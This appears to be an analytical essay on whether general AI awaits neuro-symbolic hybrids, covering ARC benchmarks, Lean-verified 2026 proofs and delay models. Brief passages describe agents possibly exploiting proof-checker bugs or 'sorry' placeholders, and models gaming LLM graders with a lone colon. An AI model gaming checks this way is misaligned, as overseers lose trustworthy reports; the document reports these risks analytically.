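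New blocks can build on earlier ones. In physics, DreamCoder formed vector operations from general operations on numbers and lists. It then built a pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used for both gravity and the force between electric charges.

DreamCoder did learn abstractions, but within narrow limits. People still chose the initial building blocks for each subject and collected sets of related problems. Some of the problems had to be easy enough for its first search to solve, because otherwise it had no solutions to compare. Comparing them took a lot of computation, since two programs may share a piece only after one is rewritten in an equivalent form. DreamCoder also started afresh in each subject, so what it had learned about drawing didn't help with physics.

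### AlexNot and the concepts its authors supplied

In December 2026 Nicky Case and Nora Danger tested how far search can go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, runs an evolutionary search, which varies its candidate programs and keeps the better ones. It selects for programs that are short and make few errors. A program that stored the example grids would make no errors, but it would be long, so a short rule that reproduces them ranks higher. AlexNot also keeps a range of good candidates instead of settling on one.

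AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the benchmark, whose puzzles usually combine two or more rules. It needed 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. The third-best entry in the 2025 contest scored 12.64%, though on a different set of puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contest.

AlexNot processes 240 puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, so Case and Danger had plenty of time to also run NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, on the same puzzles. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. NVARC alone had scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, according to ARC Prize, and 27.64% on the public leaderboard, according to NVIDIA, whose team built it. AlexNot therefore seems to have added about 4 or about 7.5 percentage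 points, depending on which NVARC score is the right comparison.

The best systems now score far higher than both. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this year's contest, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Even a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard. AlexNot is therefore interesting mainly for its low cost and what it does without any training data.

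AlexNot's result is less informative about learned abstraction, because its developers supplied the concepts. They guided the search with pattern-matchers for "core knowledge", meaning ideas that nearly all humans share, such as movement, counting and the difference between same and different. The designers of ARC built the puzzles from the same kind of ideas, so AlexNot started with suitable concepts and only had to find the right combination. Doing so is a real achievement, since each combination is new, but it is closer to combining known concepts than to inventing them.

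Case and Danger also adapted AlexNot to recover equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data. They have sketched but not built a system in which LLMs would use ideas from DreamCoder and AlexNot to turn themselves into hybrids. They don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI.

### What the Tufts robot learned

The question of who supplied the concepts also applies to the robot study that Marcus welcomed. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a hybrid with vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The hybrid solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, and 78% of the time when an unfamiliar fourth block was added. The neural models succeeded at most 34% of the time on the original puzzle and never with the fourth block. Tufts University's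 *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* adds that the hybrid trained in 34 minutes, while the standard model took more than a day and a half.

The hybrid's planner works from a list of each action's conditions and effects, written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. To move block A onto block C, for instance, nothing may be on top of either block, and C must be larger than A. The effect is that A is on C. These rules stay the same when someone adds a fourth block, so the planner can produce a longer plan. In the standard puzzle, the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 15. A network that has learned whole sequences of movements has no such rules to apply to the larger puzzle.

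But the planner doesn't move the arm, and longer plans give the arm more chances to fail. If the 95% success rate came from seven independent moves, each move worked about 99.3% of the time, and 15 such moves would all succeed about 90% of the time. The actual rate was 78%, which suggests that the fourth block also made the task harder in some other way, perhaps because the arm had to handle positions it had not practised.

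The robot learned to control its arm, but the planner and its language were built in. The origin of the puzzle's description matters most here, but it is less clear. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had already presented a framework that combines learned control with symbolic abstraction of the task, using only a few demonstrations of each skill. Pierrick Lorang and Matthias Scheutz worked on both projects, so the newer robot may well have formed part of its description in the same way. If it did, the study is modest evidence that a machine can learn symbols in a small world. If people wrote the whole description, the study shows only that correct rules are useful once someone has them. Either way, Marcus is right to call the model purpose-built.

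Robotics researchers used to write these descriptions by hand. According to *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026), most hybrid methods still need people to define the predicates, which are statements such as "A is on C" that can be true or false. The paper proposes a system, ENAP, that doesn't need predicates defined by hand. It takes raw, unlabeled recordings of what a robot saw and did, and finds an automaton in them, which is a set of distinct states and the steps that lead from one to another. The symbols in such a system come from experience, but only of the tasks in the recordings.

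### LLMs that write their own rules

LLMs have changed the question because they start each new problem with a very large stock of concepts learned from human language and code, whereas DreamCoder had to build its vocabulary from a few dozen building blocks. An LLM can guess that a group of coloured cells is an object, name it, write a rule for how it moves and run the rule as a program.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, tests whether models can use such a vocabulary in unfamiliar situations. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, and must find out by trial what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the player's number of actions in a game with the number people need when they first play it. At first the results supported the critics. The Decoder's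 *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%.

By July a harness could get far more out of similar models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, which has an LLM treat each game as a physicist would treat an unknown system. Suppose a blue square moves three cells to the right whenever the player presses a certain button:

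1. The LLM decides which parts of the grid are objects and which properties to track, such as the square's position, x.
2. It writes a program for what it thinks happens, in this case x = x + 3.
3. The harness compares the program's predictions with every move so far. If the square once stopped at a grey cell, the prediction for that move is wrong, and the LLM adds a rule about walls.
4. Once the predictions fit, the system plans inside the program, where trying a move costs nothing, and then plays the plan in the real game.

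GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in an ordinary setup and 95.35% with Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%. Zeng and colleagues did not change the models' weights, so the networks must already have had most of the ability they needed.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the programs. Schema ran each game once and, if the score was below 80, ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Better memory may also explain part of the gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, neither of which added a symbolic component. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

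Two months later a model did much of this without Schema. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. In one game its notes recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several moving parts. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person.

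| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next, in a form people cannot read. Adding explicit symbols therefore doesn't explain the large difference between the two columns, which suggests that the models were losing track of what they had worked out.

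Writing programs didn't always help. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, by Trelis, describes about three months of work with Lewis Hemens on getting language models to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in Python, which resulted in a score of 1.67%. They had to fit their models within the contest's computing limits, so the score is weak evidence about frontier models. But in June 2026 a small open-source LLM that plays by writing and running Python won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, according to ARC Prize (2026). Its developers, Tufa Labs, later won that contest with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. Giving a model an interpreter is evidently not enough. The model also has to generate good ideas for programs, which depends on its training and on how well the harness lets it test them.

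### Who gains from these results

If LLMs can propose the abstractions, the add-on argument becomes stronger but needs revising, because it assumed that every necessary part already existed. The part Marcus most wanted, a system that builds its own model of a new situation, did not exist when he asked for it in 2020. Neural training has since supplied much of it, and the symbolic part needed to be little more than an interpreter or a place to keep notes. On this account, needing symbols adds hardly any delay, because the difficult ability comes from better networks.

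Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees the same result as a vindication. He has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and an OpenAI product now builds and uses them. He can fairly claim that such models turned out to be useful. But a neural network produced these models itself, which weakens his critique as a reason to expect a long delay.

Marcus also says that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Doing well at the games doesn't rule out such problems. ARC Prize builds the games only from core knowledge, so a model has to discover new rules but can describe them with familiar concepts like objects, walls and keys. A model can also test any guess immediately, for example by walking into something it suspects is a wall.

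By contrast, a company that wants to know why its customers are leaving has no grid that shows it the relevant objects. "Dissatisfied" may be one condition or five. Each experiment takes months, and a rival may cut its prices in the meantime. Several wrong models could fit all the available data, as a reasoning shortcut does. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is only weak evidence about this kind of work, so critics can reasonably say that the delay they predict still applies to it.

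ARC Prize still treats the question as open. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The evidence that machines can invent is already stronger than the puzzles alone suggest. The foundation points to the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, and to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859 almost certainly needed some new ideas. But mathematicians had already stated both problems exactly, and critics say that machines cannot yet choose what to represent in general.

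The evidence therefore favours the add-on argument wherever a system can test its rules quickly and easily. There, the ability to form models of new situations went from almost nothing to roughly human efficiency within a year, and most of the improvement came from the networks and their memory. There is too little evidence to show that this ability will carry over to settings where feedback is slow and nobody has settled on the right concepts. A failure there would support the critics' forecast of a long wait, but it wouldn't show that the need for symbols caused the delay, because a purely neural system would face the same problem.

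## Find out what formal verifiers can and cannot check

Mathematics has the best feedback of any intellectual work, because a program can check every step of a proof. AI made great progress in mathematics in 2026, and both sides of the dispute can cite it. Supporters of the add-on argument can say that an old symbolic component seems to have helped a good network a lot. Critics can reply that most work has no such checker. The strength of both points depends on what the checkers contributed to the discoveries, and on whether a model can learn without one.

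### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the year's formal proofs are in Lean, the language and proof checker that AlphaProof also used. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that if n is even, then n × n is even. A number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k, so the proof has to supply a number whose double is n × n. The number k × n works because 2 × (k × n) = (2k) × n = n × n. Lean checks that each equality follows from a rule it already has, such as the rule for regrouping a product, and accepts the proof. If the proof supplied k × k instead, Lean would reject it, because 2 × (k × k) is half of n × n.

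A small program inside Lean, the kernel, makes this decision. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". A proof term is the complete, explicit version of a proof. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a search program or an LLM wrote it, so nobody has to trust the LLM.

Lean lets users write "sorry" as a placeholder for parts of a proof they have not written yet. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that this placeholder makes any goal disappear. Anyone checking an AI's proof has to search for such placeholders and for extra assumptions.

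The kernel can also have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a short spike of bugs but has seen no agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under heavy supervision, wrote one of them, con-leche, along with a formal proof that it is sound if standard set theory is consistent. A false proof would now have to pass several kernels written in different programming languages, so the checker is rarely the weak point.

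### Practice without a human marker

A checker can also help train a network, and it only has to accept or reject each attempt. Suppose an LLM writes 64 proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts four. Each accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and each rejected one gets 0, so the average is 4/64, or 0.0625. A common training method compares each reward with this average. It makes the LLM more likely to write each accepted proof, with a weight of 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375, and slightly less likely to write each rejected one, with a weight of 0.0625. Over many theorems, the LLM comes to favour the kinds of step that lead to valid proofs.

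If all 64 attempts fail, each attempt's score equals the average, so the LLM learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty, which is one reason AlphaProof trained on simpler versions of very hard problems.

Formal verifiers can check proofs far faster than human experts can. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, which concerns ten research-level problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. No group of experts could mark millions of practice proofs. De Moura reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

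Very large proofs still take a lot of computing power to check. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he describes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena blog.

Training with a verifier makes valid outputs more likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular output is valid. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a model to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. To enforce a rule, the verifier has to stay in place after training and block any output that fails its check.

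### What Lean contributed to the results of 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Buzzard estimates that around 45% of the papers include Lean code.

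OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and over half the papers had no Lean code, so the mistake could easily have fallen among them by chance. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to trust the formalised papers. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

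The release also suggests that the model could find proofs without Lean. OpenAI published hundreds of papers that had no formal version and promised to add more formalisations as it obtained them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier group of results from August, reports that the model first found the arguments, then people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and after that it wrote the Lean versions.

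In May, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, so even that step did not depend on Lean. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies.

For local smoothing, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, the proof also came before the Lean version. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version the next day, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI's announcement of the proof, also included a theoretical physics result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. DoNews reports that Lean had checked the mathematics and computer science results, while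 outside experts are reviewing the physics result.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because Levent Alpöge published it only as Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an archive of 17 million lines with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and a prose draft of over 250,000 pages that Alpöge chose not to release. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating a method that works for curves over finite fields. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But he had guided Claude for months, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

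Nobody could have trusted an argument of this size without a checker. Even if each lemma had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 56% chance of at least one mistake among 819,000 lemmas. Lean probably also helped during the work by exposing faulty lemmas before Claude built on them, though it is unclear how much.

| Result in 2026 | Who or what found it | Lean's part |
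|---|---|---|
| Distances in the plane (May) | General-purpose OpenAI model | None in the original check |
| Ten results (August) | Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | Checked them afterwards |
| Navier–Stokes equations (September) | 10,000 OpenAI agents | Checked the result; part in the search unclear |
| 372 problems (October) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Checked some of the results |
| Local smoothing (October) | OpenAI model | Checked it within a day |
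| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge and Claude | Checked it, and probably caught errors along the way |

The Navier–Stokes entry relies on Quanta Magazine. Overall, Lean seems to have done more to confirm these results than to find them, though it could have helped find them if the developers used its proof checks in training. According to a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, the Lean community's forum, OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model used no tools, including Lean. That describes how the model answered the problems, and Lean could still have been used to train it.

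This weakens the critique in one respect, since networks evidently found major proofs without a formal verifier directing them. It also helps the add-on argument, because laboratories got formal proofs quickly when they wanted them, and individual researchers can now do the same. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model check their own papers. In his introduction to that post, Buzzard says he would probably not have believed it in 2024.

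### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one people meant. Buzzard illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample that is easy to miss. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it has no valid proof.

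Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a definition accidentally requires a number to be greater than five and less than three. No such number exists, so any theorem about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

There was little danger of this with the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Other statements are much harder to inspect. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement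 depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

Sometimes the code covers less than the paper. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 October results with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, so this is more a warning to readers than a fault in the proofs.

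A checker also doesn't test whether a proof explains anything. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end when Maier wrote about it. The blog post *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* similarly complains that the Lean proof of one of OpenAI's results gave the post's author no understanding. This matters less for forecasting what AI can do than it does to mathematicians.

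The gap between specification and intent is usually wider in software, where there is no library of vetted statements of what customers want. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean*. Compression suits formal proof because its most obvious requirement is short: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets that requirement, so someone has to add that files should normally get smaller.

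Most products have many requirements. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its nurses and gives ten requirements in ordinary language, such as "nobody should work too many nights in a row". An AI has a 95% chance of translating each one correctly into formal terms, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A perfect checker doesn't raise this figure, because it compares the program only with the translation. With 50 requirements, the figure drops to 8%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the AI would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each one.

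Real mistakes tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can spoil several requirements, so the chance of a perfect specification is probably better than 60%. Testing the finished schedule would also reveal some of the mistakes. But formal proof faces another difficulty when software acts on the physical world. Suppose a rule stops a robot whenever a person is within two metres, and a verifier blocks every movement that breaks the rule. Marra and colleagues point out that such guarantees depend on assumptions about perception, and the rule won't protect a person the camera misses.

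### Work without a specification

Much of what a general AI would have to do can't be stated precisely enough for a formal verifier to check. A researcher can specify that a program should run without errors, but not what would count as an interesting result. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

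Two questions are a small sample, and models have improved since July. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that verifiers mainly improve the parts of a job they can check. Code that crashes gives an error message, but an experiment can run without errors and still fail to test what it was meant to test.

Critics can fairly take this as a reason to expect longer timelines, but it is weak evidence that missing symbolic components are causing the delay, because the verifier already exists and lacks something to verify.

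### Learning without a verifier

Developers can replace the verifier with a learned grader, usually another LLM. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models using a grader that checked answers against a list of criteria for each question. Models trained this way did up to about 30% better on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, than models trained on a single overall score. HealthBench also uses an LLM to grade answers against criteria, so some of the gain could come from learning to satisfy that kind of grader.

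LLM graders are easier to fool than Lean. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LLM graders often passed an "answer" that was only a colon or an empty opening phrase. They trained a grader to resist these tricks, but a model being trained against it may find others.

Even a fairly accurate grader can reward more bad answers than good ones on hard tasks. Suppose it passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and only 200 of a model's 10,000 attempts are good. It will pass 190 good answers and 490 bad ones, so 72% of the rewards go to bad answers. Training would still help at first, because a good answer is 19 times as likely to pass, but it would also teach the model whatever makes the bad answers look good to the grader. Learned graders therefore work best when the model already succeeds fairly often, or when people can regularly check a sample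 of the grades.

Models could also write the specifications. They have done poorly at translating contracts and textbook theorems into logic, which is a reason for caution, but comparing independent translations can catch some errors. Suppose two models separately translate each of the hospital's ten requirements, and people examine every disagreement. A mistake then goes undetected only if both models make it. If each model mistranslates at most 5% of requirements and their mistakes are independent, that happens at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time per requirement, and all ten are free of undetected errors at least 97.5% of the time. However, LLMs learn from similar text, so they are likely to share misunderstandings.

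In mathematics, proving a theorem can also help confirm that it was stated correctly. Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the classification is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Most fields lack this safeguard. A nurse schedule, for example, can satisfy all its requirements even if they are the wrong ones.

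The most promising reply is that skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work, in which case a laboratory would not need a verifier for every job. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) examined over 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not make similar gains elsewhere. The training method seemed to explain much of this. In a controlled comparison using only mathematical problems, models trained by reward generalised well to other subjects, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

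Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found more limited transfer in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Reward training in other subjects readily improved models at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text LLMs first learn from. Models improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised those tasks directly. This suggests that reward training works partly by drawing out what a model has already learned, so transfer should be weakest where the model has seen few examples.

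Both studies measured transfer mostly with tasks that have definite answers, and both used models far weaker than those of late 2026. The newer evidence is less controlled. OpenAI's model for the May result was general-purpose, and the AI that verified zlib had no special training in theorem proving, so broad training can evidently produce expert work in a specialised field. But a proof or a program is still right or wrong, whether or not a machine checks it. The study by Kirgis and colleagues involves something closer to the kind of judgement at issue, and the agents' engineering skill was not enough for it.

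## Estimate the delay in years

General AI needs other work besides building a hybrid, so an estimate of the delay depends on how long each kind of work will take and how much the two overlap.

### Two schedules

Let C be the number of years the hybrid needs and S the number of years everything else needs, both counted from today. If both kinds of work start now, general AI arrives when the slower one finishes. It would have arrived after S years if it needed no hybrid, so:

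delay = max(0, C − S)

If C is smaller than S, the hybrid is ready before anyone needs it, so there is no delay. But laboratories might ignore the hybrid until scaling stalls and everything else is in place, in which case general AI arrives after S + C years, a delay of C years.

An invented example shows how much the schedule matters. Suppose the critics are right that general AI needs a hybrid, and everything else takes four years. The hybrid might turn out to be easy, moderately hard or very hard:

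| Years the hybrid needs | Probability | Delay in parallel | Delay in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.15 | 10 | 14 |
| **Mean** | | 1.75 | 3.95 |
| **Median** | | 0 | 1 |

The mean delay in the parallel case is 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.75 years. The 15% chance that the hybrid is very hard accounts for 1.5 of those years. But the median delay is 0, so the missing component will probably not delay general AI.

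These figures assume that the critique is right. If there is a 50% chance that it is, both mean delays halve, to about 0.9 years in parallel and 2 years in sequence, and the chance of a ten-year delay in parallel drops from 15% to 7.5%. Switching from sequential to parallel work reduces the mean delay slightly more than halving the probability does, so in this example, how laboratories organise their research matters about as much as whether Marcus is right.

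General AI can arrive sooner even when the delay is longer. If everything else takes one year instead of four, and work on the hybrid runs in parallel, the mean delay rises from 1.75 to 2.95 years because more of the hybrid work is left over at the end. But the mean arrival time falls from 5.75 to 3.95 years. People who expect very fast progress in everything else should therefore expect a longer delay if a component is missing.

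### A rule for the waiting time

C is the weak point of the example because nobody knows how long it will take to find an undiscovered method. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases his estimate on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again.

Suppose the last discovery of the relevant size came t years ago and the next will come x years from now, so that the whole gap is t + x years. If there is nothing special about today, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than x years only if that fraction is below t/(t + x), so:

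chance of waiting more than x years = t/(t + x)

The formula equals one half at x = t, so the median wait is t. It equals three-quarters at x = t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the discovery comes within that time. The transformer is nine years old, so Alexander gets a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are about five and sixteen years.

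These numbers support Alexander's claim that general AI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm, but they don't show that the delay would be small. If the median wait for a new paradigm is nine years and everything else takes four, the median delay is five years, even if the two proceed in parallel.

The rule also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years. The probability of longer waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, so the rule can't be used directly to calculate a mean delay. Limiting the length of the wait makes the average finite, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of limit. Counting every wait of over 50 years as 50 gives an average of 17 years, and raising the limit to 100 gives 22.

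An even bigger problem is when to start the clock:

| Starting point | Years so far | 25% chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early work on neural hybrids (1990) | 36 | 12 years | 36 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| LLMs that run code (2023) | 3 | 1 year | 3 years |

A critic can argue for counting from 1990, since researchers have been trying to combine rules and networks since about then and still have no general method. That gives an even chance of success only by 2062. But this counts from when people began working on the problem, whereas Alexander counts from the last success. If each success restarts the count, AlphaGo and LLMs that run code should both have restarted it.

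The right date depends on which hybrid the critic wants. The wait is already over for a critic who would accept an LLM with tools. But a critic who wants a system that forms its own concepts in any setting can fairly say that the wait since 1990 continues, though the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 are at least a partial success.

The rule also treats a year in the 1990s, when few people worked on neural networks, the same as a year now. Suppose the amount of research has doubled every five years since 1990. The next five years will then contain as much work as the previous 36, so if progress depends on work rather than time, the median wait is five years. Alexander acknowledges that discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out, but thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, he expects the next discovery to come sooner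 than the rule implies and calls the rule "a useful upper bound". That seems reasonable for AI as a whole, but less so for hybrids, which have received only a small share of the extra effort.

Alexander expects laboratories to leave new paradigms alone until scaling stalls. That is hard to reconcile with the parallel schedule, because the delay would then be all of C. He could still be right that only a few months of confusion will follow the stall, if somebody has been working on the proposals before then.

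To allow for this, suppose research on the hybrid runs at a fraction r of full speed until everything else is ready, and at full speed after that. The delay is then max(0, C − rS). Setting r to 1 gives the parallel schedule, and 0 gives the sequential one. In the invented example, the mean delay is 2.55 years at half speed and 2.95 years at quarter speed. The median is zero in both cases, because four years at quarter speed is enough to finish a one-year project. So a little early research removes the delay if the hybrid is easy, but shortens it only slightly if the hybrid is very hard.

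### How fast laboratories adopt new methods

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method, but DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November and Google released one in December. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 and described how it had trained it. Anthropic added a reasoning mode to Claude in February. So the main competitors caught up with the basic idea within about five months.

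The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the leading laboratories are not so committed to one approach that they cannot change it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with another researcher, Tsvi, he counts two major changes of direction in four years. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. The first change came with ChatGPT, released in November 2022, which added training on human judgements and so raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. The second came with reasoning models, which added training on problems with answers that a program can check.

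The five months measure how long it took to copy a method after someone had shown that it worked, not how long it took to find it. Reasoning models were also unusually easy to adopt because they used the same kind of network, the same chips and much of the same software as earlier LLMs. Some competitors had probably started work on them before September. A method that required a different kind of network would take longer to adopt.

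The laboratories' existing computers should shorten the wait in either case, but they were chosen to run neural networks. A hybrid that mostly runs a network and sometimes calls a solver would use them well. One that spends most of its time on branching symbolic search might not, because their graphics chips work best when they do the same calculation on many pieces of data at once.

Smaller companies are working on some of the alternatives. In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, which aims to combine deep learning with program synthesis. LeCun's company is also trying to avoid relying on LLMs, though its approach isn't symbolic. Such companies could shorten the delay without building general AI themselves if they produced a result convincing enough for a larger laboratory to copy.

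In Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path*, an interview for Communications of the ACM, Marcus complains that venture capitalists want to invest only in LLMs and that there is "no oxygen left for anything else". He makes an exception for Google DeepMind and counts AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, as a hybrid. If he is right about the investors, r is low and the delay is closer to the sequential figure.

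A shortage of money will probably hold back large-scale tests of hybrids more than new ideas. Two people built SAT-RL and two built AlexNot, so researchers can test many ideas cheaply, but AlphaProof took an enormous amount of computing power to train. Laboratories could run large tests fairly quickly once they wanted to.

Laboratories have already added cheap symbolic tools without waiting for scaling to stall, but they would find it harder to adopt a method that meant giving up an expensive training run. The parallel schedule therefore seems about right for components that attach to an LLM, and the sequential schedule is more plausible for anything meant to replace one.

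### Whether AI can speed up the search

AI could shorten both C and S if it speeds up AI research. The effect on the delay depends on which kind of work gets faster. Using the invented example in parallel, with AI doubling the speed of some or all of the work:

| What AI speeds up | Mean delay | Mean time until general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.75 years | 5.75 years |
| Everything | 0.88 years | 2.88 years |
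| Everything except the hybrid | 2.55 years | 4.55 years |

If AI speeds up everything, the delay halves. If it speeds up only the engineering, not the search for the missing idea, general AI still arrives sooner, but the need for a hybrid accounts for a larger share of the remaining wait.

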